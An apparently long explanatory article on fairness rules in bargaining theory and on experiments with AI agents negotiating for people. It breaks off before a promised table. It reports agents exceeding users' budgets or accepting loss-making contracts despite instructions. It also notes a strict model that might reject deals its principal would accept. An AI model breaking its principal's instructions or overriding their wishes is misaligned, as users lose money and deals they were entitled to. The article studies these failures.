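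One remedy is to keep maximising the average but limit how much anyone can lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives ways to maximise total welfare subject to limits on harm to individuals or groups, and illustrates them with people's real preferences about choices such as kidney allocation. If the supply contract had to avoid any loss, Lopsided would have the highest total of the remaining options.

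The theory also assumes that every player has well-defined payoffs, which may not be true of language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices between economic options change with how the options are presented. An agent's measured alignment could then depend on the wording of the test. Agents may also misjudge one another's payoffs. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that did not know their opponents' payoffs assumed they were similar to their own. The paper's model of this behaviour implies that very dissimilar agents will miss the outcome with the highest total payoff.

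Finally, principals may act strategically when they instruct their agents. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, treats each agent as a fixed rule that turns its principal's report into an action. The most a principal can gain by misreporting is the payoff from the best action any report could produce, minus the payoff from the action an honest report produces. For example, suppose an advertiser's agent bids the value she reports in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. An honest report earns her nothing even if she wins, so she does better by reporting a lower value.

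Misreporting can also benefit a principal because other agents react to it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses two firms whose learning agents decide how much to produce. Each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit, and each earns a profit of 1/36 if both report it honestly. If one firm tells its agent that its cost is 3/8, the agent produces more and the rival's agent cuts back. The misreporting firm's profit rises to 1/32, and its rival's falls to 1/64. The firm gains by giving its agent preferences that differ from its own, which would be a defect by the standard of individual alignment.

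When both firms misreport, they settle on reporting costs of 2/5 and each earns only 1/50, a kind of prisoner's dilemma. But in another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, both users misreport and both get more than they would have by reporting honestly.

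## Fair division, and what happens when agents hold different fairness rules

A gain of 10 adds the same amount to average welfare or total surplus whoever receives it. Fairness rules also depend on who gets how much. Economists and philosophers have proposed many such rules, and two agents that each follow a respectable rule can still fail to agree.

### Four rules and three projects

Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, can carry out one of three joint projects. Compared with no deal, project E brings gains of (5, 5), M brings (9, 4) and L brings (14, 2), with Ash's gain first. All three are Pareto-efficient, because switching from one to another always leaves one firm worse off.

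Let *gᵢ* be party *i*'s gain, and let *bᵢ* be the largest gain it could get from a deal that leaves no one worse off. The table shows each project's score under four rules, with the project selected under each rule in bold.

| Rule | Score to maximise | E (5, 5) | M (9, 4) | L (14, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | *g*₁ + *g*₂ | 10 | 13 | **16** |
| Nash | *g*₁ × *g*₂ | 25 | **36** | 28 |
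| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the smaller of *g*₁/*b*₁ and *g*₂/*b*₂ | 0.36 | **0.64** | 0.40 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of *g*₁ and *g*₂ | **5** | 4 | 2 |

The utilitarian rule maximises total surplus. The Nash rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the parties' gains. A switch increases that product if one party's gain grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks. Going from M to L multiplies Ash's gain by 1.56 but halves Birch's, so the Nash rule ranks M above L.

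Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party should get the same fraction of its best possible gain, which is 14 for Ash and 5 for Birch. None of the three projects makes the fractions equal, so each project's score in the table is the smaller of its two fractions. The egalitarian rule, also known as *maximin*, maximizes the gain of whoever gains least.

### The axioms behind the rules

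Bargaining theorists usually defend a rule by listing properties, or *axioms*, that any good rule should have. The next table follows the list in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), with one correction. The table assumes that the parties can also choose gambles between outcomes.

| Property | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
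|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen outcome is efficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swapping the parties' names changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescaling one party's payoffs changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing an option that the rule did not choose changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No one loses when the options improve | No | No | In part | Yes |

Nash proved that his rule is the only one with the first four properties, but someone who rejects one of these axioms can favour a different rule. According to *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), it is widely recognised that no single approach to bargaining is correct.

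Rescaling one party's payoffs can change which option a rule picks. If an evaluator measures Birch's payoffs in a unit one third as large, Birch's gains become 15, 12 and 6, and all four rules pick M. With a unit one tenth as large, the utilitarian rule picks E and the egalitarian rule picks L, the reverse of their original choices. Using either rule therefore requires a defensible way to compare payoffs between parties. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules require only each party's own preferences, including those between gambles.

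Adding an option that nobody takes can change which project the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects. Suppose Ash's agent adds a fourth project worth (30, 1). Ash's best possible gain is now 30, and M provides only 30% of it. The rule selects L instead, and Birch's gain falls from 4 to 2. An agent could exploit this by inventing options that appear very good for its own side.

The fourth project doesn't change the Nash rule's choice, but the rule has a similar weakness. If L improved from (14, 2) to (20, 2), its product would rise to 40. The rule would then choose L, leaving Birch worse off by 2 even though no project had become worse for anyone.

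The fourth project shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not fully satisfy the last property in the table, although Stastny and colleagues say it does. The rule guarantees only that a party won't lose from new options that leave the other party's best possible gain unchanged.

Three of the rules also depend on the baseline, so a threat can change which deal they select as fair. Suppose Ash's agent credibly threatens to leave Birch 5 worse off if there is no deal. Birch's gains, measured from this new baseline, become 10, 9 and 7. The egalitarian rule moves from E to M, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules move from M to L. The utilitarian choice stays the same because the threat adds 5 to every total.

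### Fairness or bargaining power?

The Nash rule tends to favour the stronger bargainer. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two agents divide a pie. The first agent's utility is its share *x*, and the second's is √(1 − *x*), which makes the second agent risk-averse. The Nash rule gives the first agent two thirds of the pie, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it about 62%, leaving somewhat more for the risk-averse agent.

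The Nash rule also describes how patient agents would bargain. Suppose two agents who care only about their own shares take turns proposing a split, and each rejection multiplies the pie's value by *δ*, a number below 1. Standard theory predicts that the first proposer gets 1/(1 + *δ*) of the pie. This share is 53% if *δ* is 0.9, and it approaches half, the Nash split, as *δ* approaches 1.

If one side has more bargaining power, theorists often use a weighted version of the rule, which raises each party's gain to the power of that party's weight before multiplying. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) defines this version for any set of weights. The weighted rule picks L if Ash has more than about 61% of the weight, and E if Ash has less than about 28%.

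People may not consider such results fair. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that the Nash rule tends to respond more strongly to one side's advantage than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does. It cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello as some evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky.

### The alpha-fairness family

*Alpha-fairness* links three of the four rules through one number, *α*, which sets how much extra weight goes to the party with the smaller gain. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, define it as

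*F_α* = Σ*ᵢ* *gᵢ*^(1−*α*)/(1 − *α*), or Σ*ᵢ* log *gᵢ* when *α* = 1.

Setting *α* to 0 gives the utilitarian sum. Setting it to 1 gives the Nash rule, because the outcome with the highest sum of logarithms also has the highest product. As *α* grows without limit, the choice approaches the egalitarian one. For Ash and Birch, L scores highest when *α* is below about 0.67, M between 0.67 and 3.6, and E above that. Choosing *α* is a value judgement, but stating it as a number lets others see which judgement was made.

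For any *α* above 0, the family satisfies the *Pigou–Dalton principle*. Moving gain from a better-off party to a worse-off one raises the score if the total stays the same and the transfer does not reverse their positions.

When *α* is 1 or more, the formula works only if every party gains something. In the supply contract, the outsider C never gains, so if C counts, the Nash product is zero for every outcome except Collusive, for which it is negative. An evaluator could instead rule out deals that harm anyone and then apply the rules to the buyer and seller. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all pick Balanced, while the utilitarian rule would pick Lopsided.

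### Envy and inequality

When people divide separate items, fairness can also depend on how each person sees the others' shares. A division is *envy-free* if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. This means *vᵢ*(*Aᵢ*) ≥ *vᵢ*(*Aⱼ*) for every pair of people, where *vᵢ*(*Aⱼ*) is how much person *i* values person *j*'s share. A weaker standard, *proportionality*, requires each of *n* people to get at least 1/*n* of the total value as they see it. Both standards use each person's own valuations, so neither compares one person's payoff with another's.

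Avoiding envy can require waste. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three items and two people, here called Ana and Ben. Ana values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

If Ana gets the first item, Ben gets the second and they throw the third away, their payoffs are (45, 40) and neither envies the other. Giving Ben the third item raises the payoffs to (45, 65), but Ana now prefers Ben's two items, which she values at 55. Every way of handing out all three items leaves someone envious, so no envy-free division is efficient.

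Other measures depend only on how unequal the payoffs are. The *Gini index* of a two-party deal in which neither side loses is |*g*₁ − *g*₂| / (2(*g*₁ + *g*₂)). It is 0 for E, 0.19 for M and 0.375 for L. An evaluator must be able to compare payoffs between parties to use it, and it doesn't measure how large they are, so gains of (5, 5) and (50, 50) get the same score.

### Levelling down

A rule based only on equality ranks Stalled (20, 20) above Lopsided (95, 15), although Stalled gives the buyer 75 less and the seller only 5 more. If these were the only two options, the egalitarian rule would also select Stalled, because the lowest payoff is 20 in Stalled and 15 in Lopsided. The Nash and utilitarian rules would select Lopsided.

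Under pure equality, No deal also ranks above Lopsided, even though both firms do better under Lopsided. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of problem the *levelling-down objection*. If equality is good in itself, making a well-off person worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody.

Language models sometimes level down, making one party worse off without making anyone better off. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), five models judged how one player had proposed to divide $30 with another. A model could accept the division and keep a $10 reward, or spend part of the reward to wipe out the proposer's earnings. The other player got the same amount either way. Several models punished unfair divisions, much as people do. Punishment might discourage unfairness if the same players met again, but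 each trial involved new players.

Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one value among several, so No deal is more equal than Lopsided but still worse overall. Others avoid the objection by giving more weight to gains for worse-off people instead of valuing equality itself. Alpha-fairness does this, and because its score rises with each party's gain, an outcome that is worse for everyone never scores higher.

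A score that subtracts a penalty for inequality, such as *g*₁ + *g*₂ − *β*|*g*₁ − *g*₂|, needs more care. Here *β* sets the size of the penalty. If *β* is above 1, an extra unit for the better-off party lowers the score even though nobody loses. If *β* is above 1.375, No deal scores higher than Lopsided.

### Can fairness matter apart from welfare?

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2001 that the conflict with efficiency is much more general, because any evaluation method that gives weight to something other than people's welfare will sometimes favour an option that is worse for everyone.

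The argument starts with two contracts that each pay both parties 50. An evaluator prefers the first because its price is exactly halfway between the opening bids. If the evaluator's score changes continuously with the payoffs, adding a small enough benefit for both parties to the second contract will not reverse this preference. The evaluator will therefore still choose the first contract, although both parties would be better off with the second.

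The argument applies to scores that reward a lack of envy, since envy depends on who holds which items as well as on payoffs. Ana and Ben's case shows a similar conflict, because avoiding envy leaves Ben 25 worse off and Ana no better off. The argument does not undermine the four bargaining rules, which all choose efficient outcomes.

An evaluator can escape the argument by giving up continuity, considering only efficient outcomes and using fairness to choose among them. The proof also shows only that a conflict is possible, not that it is common. An evaluator whose fairness rule seldom conflicts with efficiency could accept an occasional small loss.

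A more basic disagreement is whether payoffs capture everything that matters. Many people think a deal that involves deception is worse than an honest one with the same payoffs. Kaplow and Shavell can answer that people's payoffs already include any dislike of being deceived, and that honesty is valuable because it makes later deals go better. This will not satisfy someone who thinks deception is wrong even when it has no such effects. An evaluator of AI agents may also find it easier to check whether an agent lied than to measure everyone's payoffs.

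### The price of fairness

Even a rule that always picks an efficient outcome may reduce the total. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis studied by how much in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). They define the price as the share of the best possible total that people lose by following a fairness rule. With *n* parties, the upper limits are:

| Rule | Upper limit | 2 parties | 10 parties |
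|---|---|---|---|
| Nash (also called proportional fairness) | 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* | 8.6% | 47% |
| Egalitarian | 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² | 11.1% | 67% |

Fair division therefore reduces total utility only modestly between two parties but can reduce it greatly in a large group, where the egalitarian rule may give most of the resources to whoever is hardest to help.

The limits hold only if payoffs cannot be negative, every party has the same highest possible payoff, and the set of possible payoffs is *convex*, which means that any mixture of two possible results is also possible.

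The three projects do not meet these conditions. The egalitarian rule gives up 6 of the 16 units available, or 37.5%, and the Nash rule gives up 3, or about 19%. Letting the firms choose a project by lottery would make the set of possible payoffs convex, but the egalitarian rule would still lose 37.5%. The larger problem is that Ash can gain up to 14 and Birch only 5. If an evaluator divides each firm's gains by its own maximum and considers only these three projects, all four rules pick M and no surplus is lost. The measured loss from fairness can therefore depend on how the evaluator scales the payoffs.

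### When each agent brings its own rule

Suppose Ash's agent follows the utilitarian rule and insists on L, while Birch's agent follows the egalitarian rule and insists on E. If neither gives way, both firms get nothing. Each agent's demand is fair under its own rule, but the result is the worst available under either rule.

Holding out can also be a sensible strategy. Suppose each agent names one project without knowing the other's choice, and they reach a deal only if the names match. Ash's agent does better by naming L if it thinks there is more than a 26% chance that Birch's agent will also name L. Birch's agent does better by naming E if it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that Ash's agent will also name E. If each thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other will give way, both will hold out.

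In an early formal account of this problem, Stastny and colleagues define a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria that the principals rank differently. *Normative disagreement* occurs if the principals have separately trained their agents to follow incompatible welfare functions.

Their account separates symmetric games from asymmetric ones. In a symmetric game, whenever the payoffs (*a*, *b*) are possible, so are (*b*, *a*). If two players must choose between (3, 2) and (2, 3), tossing a fair coin gives each an average of 2.5 and is acceptable under every impartial welfare function. In an asymmetric game with a choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), the utilitarian rule picks (4, 1), the egalitarian rule picks (2, 2), and the Nash rule picks a coin toss between them, with average payoffs of (3, 1.5).

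Agreeing to be impartial rules out some selfish demands. For example, when the options are (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player may want (1, 11), but no impartial welfare function ranks it above (15, 10). Impartiality cannot, however, settle a dispute like the one between Ash and Birch.

### Training agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested this with small neural networks that learned by trial and error. They used two games that each had one obvious way to cooperate (one was a repeated prisoner's dilemma) and two asymmetric bargaining problems. They compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately.

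In one training method, a version of tit-for-tat, the agent learned to maximise a chosen welfare function and to punish the other player for departing from that behaviour. Some agents maximised the total payoff, while others also tried to limit inequality.

In the more complex bargaining problem, two players collect coins on a grid. They can only collect some coins by stepping onto them together, and these coins benefit one player more than the other. Always taking these coins maximises the total payoff. An agent that dislikes inequality also lets the less fortunate player take some coins alone.

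The researchers scored each pairing so that a breakdown counted as 0 and the best outcome under either welfare function counted as 1. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the games with one obvious solution. In the coin game, two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82 and two that limited inequality scored 0.95, but a mixed pair scored only 0.12.

When the two agents swapped roles, the score was 0.92, probably because each agent was then following the rule that favoured the other player, so neither asked for more than the other would allow. If so, the breakdown happens because each side holds the rule that favours it, and principals who choose their own agents' rules may well choose such rules.

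The tit-for-tat agents also sometimes punished a player as a cheater when it was following a different fair rule. Stastny and colleagues prove that in some repeated games, two agents that each enforce their own rule can end up punishing each other forever.

These experiments are good evidence that the problem can arise, but they provide little evidence of how often it would. The players knew each other's payoffs, which real bargaining agents usually would not. In one game, the researchers also discarded agents that had failed to learn the intended rule.

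### Flexibility and its cost

To fix this, Stastny and colleagues built *norm-adaptive* agents, each with a list of welfare functions it accepts. The agent first checks whether the other player is following a different function on the list. If so, it picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that no function on the list explains. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent norm-adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was changed. In the simpler bargaining problem, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

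But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If Ash's agent accepts both L and E while Birch's accepts only E, the agents will end up with E. Each principal therefore has a reason to send an agent that accepts only that principal's favorite rule, and if both do so, they may get nothing.

Refusing to concede also limits how well an agent can protect itself. Suppose agreeing on E and agreeing on L are both equilibria. If Ash's agent sticks to its L strategy against an agent playing for E, Ash gets at most 5, since otherwise it would have a reason to abandon E. By the same reasoning about L, Birch gets at most 2. A clash can therefore give the firms at most (5, 2), and both would prefer M. An agent that reliably does better against stubborn opponents must make concessions that other opponents can exploit.

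Safe Pareto improvements could reduce the damage from a clash without requiring either agent to give up its rule. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss fairness principles, for example by debating which axioms to accept.

### Tests with language models

Most experiments with language models cover only parts of this problem. Few give two models explicit, conflicting fairness rules and measure the losses from their disagreement.

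Early models coordinated poorly when their interests differed. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had GPT-4 play a repeated game in which both players want to choose the same option but disagree on which one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, even when its partner alternated. In the same kind of game in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the final rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

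In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, a model and a person each decided who should get each disk in a set, without communicating. If they disagreed about a disk, both lost 20% of its value. Two versions of GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, were paired with recorded human choices. Each version averaged about 28.5 points, but the person averaged 32 with the larger version and only 19 with the smaller one, so the larger version left its partner better off without scoring lower itself. Telling the larger version to be greedy lowered both players' averages slightly.

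Instructing agents to be fair seems to help them reach agreement but does not guarantee it. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma3-12B divide road space between self-driving and human-driven vehicles. They told each agent either to seek a fair division or to get as much as possible. The agents agreed in 69.4% of 1,080 trials, and pairs with at least one fair agent generally did better than pairs of aggressive agents.

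If the agents failed to agree within five rounds, each group received a share of the road in proportion to its traffic density, but the delay reduced the value of that share by about 34%. The agents could plausibly apply different fairness rules, one dividing the road by number of vehicles and the other by need, especially when they were told that human drivers need more space per vehicle. The study did not test whether this difference caused any of the failures to agree.

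Training can reduce such failures. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained models to resolve disagreements between assigned personas. One of the hardest pairings matched a persona that wanted a perfectly orderly plan with one that wanted randomness, and the two still reached agreement 82.5% of the time.

A model may not apply the same fairness rule consistently. When Hosseini and Khanna asked models from 2024 to divide items fairly, the models rarely minimised inequality unless the result was also envy-free. But when given a list of possible divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the more equal ones. Two copies of the same model could therefore disagree because their users phrased the task differently.

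Newer models can also be more demanding than people. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models and 150 people whether their own share of a treasure was acceptable. The models were stricter than people overall, although they were far more willing to accept swaps that helped someone and hurt no one. They almost never accepted a swap that helped another player at their own expense. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, gave the same answer as the matching human participant only 61% of the time. An agent with such standards might turn down a deal that its principal would have accepted.

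Other agents split resources equally without finding out what each of them needs. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) calls this "perfunctory fairness". It studied agents that shared resources but needed them for different projects. The agents requested equal amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal result.

Commercial deals can also be efficient without being fair. In the 160 negotiation tasks of *From Chats to Markets*, Claude reached the Pareto frontier 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5% of the time. But Claude's deals were often lopsided, and the two models reached deals that were both efficient and fair about equally often (8.5% for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4).

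Naming a fairness rule may not be enough to make a model follow it. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, ran 600 debates in which two agents proposed ways to share scarce hospital resources. One agent received documents on an ethical framework, while the other had no framework or was told to discriminate. Against an opponent with no framework, the utilitarian agent scored 5.17 on expected survival, the utilitarian measure, while an agent that gave priority to disadvantaged patients scored 5.54.

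The agents' proposals did not always converge during the debates either. When an agent that followed the egalitarian rule faced a discriminating one, its final proposals met an average of 59% of the worst-treated patient's needs, while its opponent's met only 6%. This is only indirect evidence about normative disagreement, because the opponent was biased and did not hold a rival theory of fairness.

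*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that accommodating agents can be exploited. The models it tested divided resources with a teammate and aimed for the split with the highest combined value. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 when the teammate threatened to leave.

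With an ordinary teammate, frontier models found the best split in 84% of runs. When the teammate pushed, used guilt and threatened to walk away, they found it in only 14% and accepted the teammate's split in 81%. They asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of those runs, so they gave in despite having looked for a better deal. People also struggled with these negotiations.

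## What happens when AI agents bargain for people

Some companies already let AI agents negotiate for them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Walmart, which began using software from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not feasibly handle one by one. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, a standard for messages between agents. The standard covers how messages travel but does not require the deals agents make to be efficient or fair.

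Five experiments suggest what those deals might look like. For each, we can ask whether the agents wasted value, whether anyone ended up worse off than with no deal, and who captured the surplus.

### How the experiments worked

For Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude interview 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then traded with one another in four parallel markets without human involvement. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

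In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu had AI agents negotiate a fictional supply contract. The seller makes each unit for $30, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 40 units or 80. The agents take turns proposing a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*, for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they never agree. If *D* is the demand, the seller's profit is *T* − 30*q*, and the buyer's expected profit is 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*, where E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell. The quantity therefore determines the total surplus, and the payment determines how the agents split it.

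Zhu and colleagues had every pair of nine models haggle over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, with five different budgets for the buyer. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tested 13 models against the same simulated counterpart in a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. They programmed the counterpart, so they knew its price limit in each negotiation. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides.

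Vaccaro and colleagues varied the instructions and kept the model the same. In their competition, 253 people wrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini agents, which negotiated with one another over a chair, a lease and a job offer. MIT Sloan reports that a later version of the study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

| Experiment | What the agents settled | Models | Scale | How they could waste surplus |
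|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal (Anthropic) | Price | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 782 deals in four markets | Missed sales |
| Zhu and colleagues | Price | Nine, from GPT-3.5 to o3 | 250 negotiations per pairing | Missed sales |
| TERMS-Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | Price | 13, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 1,800 negotiations per model | Missed sales |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Quantity and payment | Nine, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro | 9,840 negotiations | Missed sales, poor terms, delay |
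| Vaccaro and colleagues | Price of a chair; several terms of a lease or job | GPT-4o-mini | About 120,000 negotiations | Missed sales, poor terms |

### Wasted value

When agents bargain only over the price of one item, they can waste surplus only if they miss a sale that would benefit both sides or if delay makes the deal less valuable. Experiments on price haggling therefore reveal much more about how agents divide value than about whether they find all of it.

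Recent models waste little by this narrow measure. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models reached a deal in at least 95% of the negotiations where one was possible. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, which reached a deal in 52%.

An AI agent that negotiates good prices can still close few sales. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, o3 was the best negotiator on price but closed a below-average share of deals at every budget. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale as a seller but closed few sales. GPT-4.1 balanced price and closing sales better, and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. Some missed deals were not a waste, because the budget was too low to cover the seller's costs.

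In Project Deal's mixed markets, employees with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than those with a Haiku agent. An Opus agent may have won a sale that would otherwise have gone to somebody else, so this difference does not prove that Haiku agents wasted value overall. The real market, where everyone had Opus, accounted for 186 of the 782 deals in the four markets, slightly less than a quarter, so there is no clear sign that giving everyone the better model increased the number of deals.

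The supply contract allows a fuller test because the agents can agree on the wrong quantity. When demand averages 40 units, an order of 40 creates an expected surplus of about $960, while an order of 60 creates about $595. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between low and high demand. Buyers usually corrected the quantity during the negotiation, but that took time.

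Liang and Xu sorted the nine models into three tiers by capability, with one model each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in every tier. The table shows how the models did when each bargained with a copy of itself.

| Tier | Surplus realised, ignoring delay | Average rounds | Surplus realised, counting delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
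| Lowest | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Before counting delay, poor terms caused 63% of the shortfall across all tiers, failed negotiations caused 24%, and loss-making contracts caused 12%. A test limited to price haggling would not have shown the losses from poor terms, the largest of the three.

The most capable tier of models found better contracts but took longer to do so, and the delay erased their advantage. Delay wasted 21–34% of the best possible surplus. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's top model, averaged 3.75 rounds and kept 51% of the surplus once delay was counted. Gemini-2.5-Flash, in the lowest tier, averaged 2.45 rounds and kept 79%. Ideal agents would have kept 96%.

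These losses depend heavily on how much profit each extra round takes away. In the experiment, each party had a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9, and every round after the first multiplied its profit by that number. A deal in round three is worth 81% of the same deal in round one at a factor of 0.9, but only 16% at 0.4. Two AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, so a firm would lose this much only if something slow happened between rounds, such as a manager's approval. For this reason, Liang and Xu treat the figures as a stress test. The finding that agents haggle longer than they need to is more reliable than the estimate of how much profit they lose by it.

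### Deals that leave someone worse off

A contract that loses money for one side fails the test of individual rationality, even if it creates value overall. Suppose a buyer with an average demand of 40 units pays $2,500 for 60. The seller makes $700, but the buyer can expect to lose about $105. Someone who looked only at the total would see a gain of about $595 and miss the buyer's loss.

Liang and Xu told every agent to reject loss-making contracts. The lowest tier still accepted them in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. Within the lowest tier, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that do not reason step by step before answering, accepted them in 36.2% and 20.0% of negotiations. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does reason this way, accepted them in 2.9%. The two weaker models were also the oldest, so reasoning may not fully explain the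 difference.

In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from resale. The seller only has to multiply its cost by the quantity, while the buyer has to estimate its sales under uncertain demand. This suggests that many agents miscalculated rather than simply ignoring their instructions.

TERMS-Bench supports that explanation. There, an agent only has to compare an offer with a price limit it has been given. When no acceptable deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, never agreed to one, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in about one case in 600. But in an extension where agents had to account for resale values, fulfilment costs and overheads, nearly a third of the deals GPT-4o-mini closed lost money. A model that respects a price limit it is given may therefore still accept a bad deal when it has to calculate the limit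 itself.

Small losses can also add up. Zhang and colleagues linked a series of these deals and charged each agent running costs. The five strongest models always stayed solvent, but GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half its sessions and Grok 4.20 in one of its four.

Agents exceeded budgets in the consumer negotiations too. GPT-3.5 went over the buyer's budget in 6.3% of cases and sold below cost in 5.8%. o3 was a stronger bargainer than GPT-4o-mini but exceeded the budget more often, in 2.7% of cases compared with 0.4%. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the overspending affected only users with less to spend.

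Going over budget breaks an instruction, but it doesn't always leave the user worse off than having no deal, because the product may be worth more to them than they planned to spend. Selling below cost is a clear loss. So is paying more than the retail price if the buyer could have bought the product at retail. Some buyer agents with large budgets paid more than retail, often after they revealed the budget and the seller raised its price to match. The DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake.

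Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, told Smith in *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* that people were not fully ready to delegate decisions to shopping agents and might use them only to search for information. The models in the study are now old, and newer results from TERMS-Bench suggest that simple breaches of a price limit are less common. Contracts where the limit is harder to work out still need an independent profit check.

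Even a perfect price check would miss some bad purchases. One Project Deal agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His interview had lasted less than ten minutes, so the agent knew little about what he had at home. The price may have been fine, but a second snowboard was probably worth much less to him than the first.

### When the stronger agent gets more

Project Deal is the best evidence that a better agent can get its user a better price for real goods. Anthropic compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.030 and 0.015) and substantial, since the average price was about $20 and the median was $12.

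In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. If both parties preferred either price to no sale, the extra $27 only moved surplus from the buyer to the seller.

Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, which makes the comparison stronger. But the agents chose their own trading partners, and only completed sales have prices. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers and sellers, the estimates may overstate how well they negotiated, although finding a good trading partner is also part of the service a user wants.

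Zhu and colleagues found that stronger agents had an advantage among models from different companies. The GPT-3.5 seller described earlier did worst, but across three weaker models, sellers still earned 9.5% less revenue on average than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to a copy of itself. Sellers' profits fall by a larger percentage than their revenue, because their costs stay the same when the price falls. If costs are 80% of the original price, a 9.5% price cut removes nearly half the profit.

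The model used as the seller also affected the discount more than the model used as the buyer. The average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, and by 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

### Why the stronger agent does not always win

Liang and Xu also found that the more capable model did better when both models came from OpenAI. As the buyer, GPT-5-mini captured 42% of the surplus when the seller was also GPT-5-mini, but only 35% when the seller was GPT-5.2, the stronger model. GPT-5.2 captured 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. This fits the result of Project Deal, where both models came from Anthropic.

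The pattern changed when models from different companies bargained with each other. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for each pairing of the three top-tier models, calculated from Liang and Xu's results.

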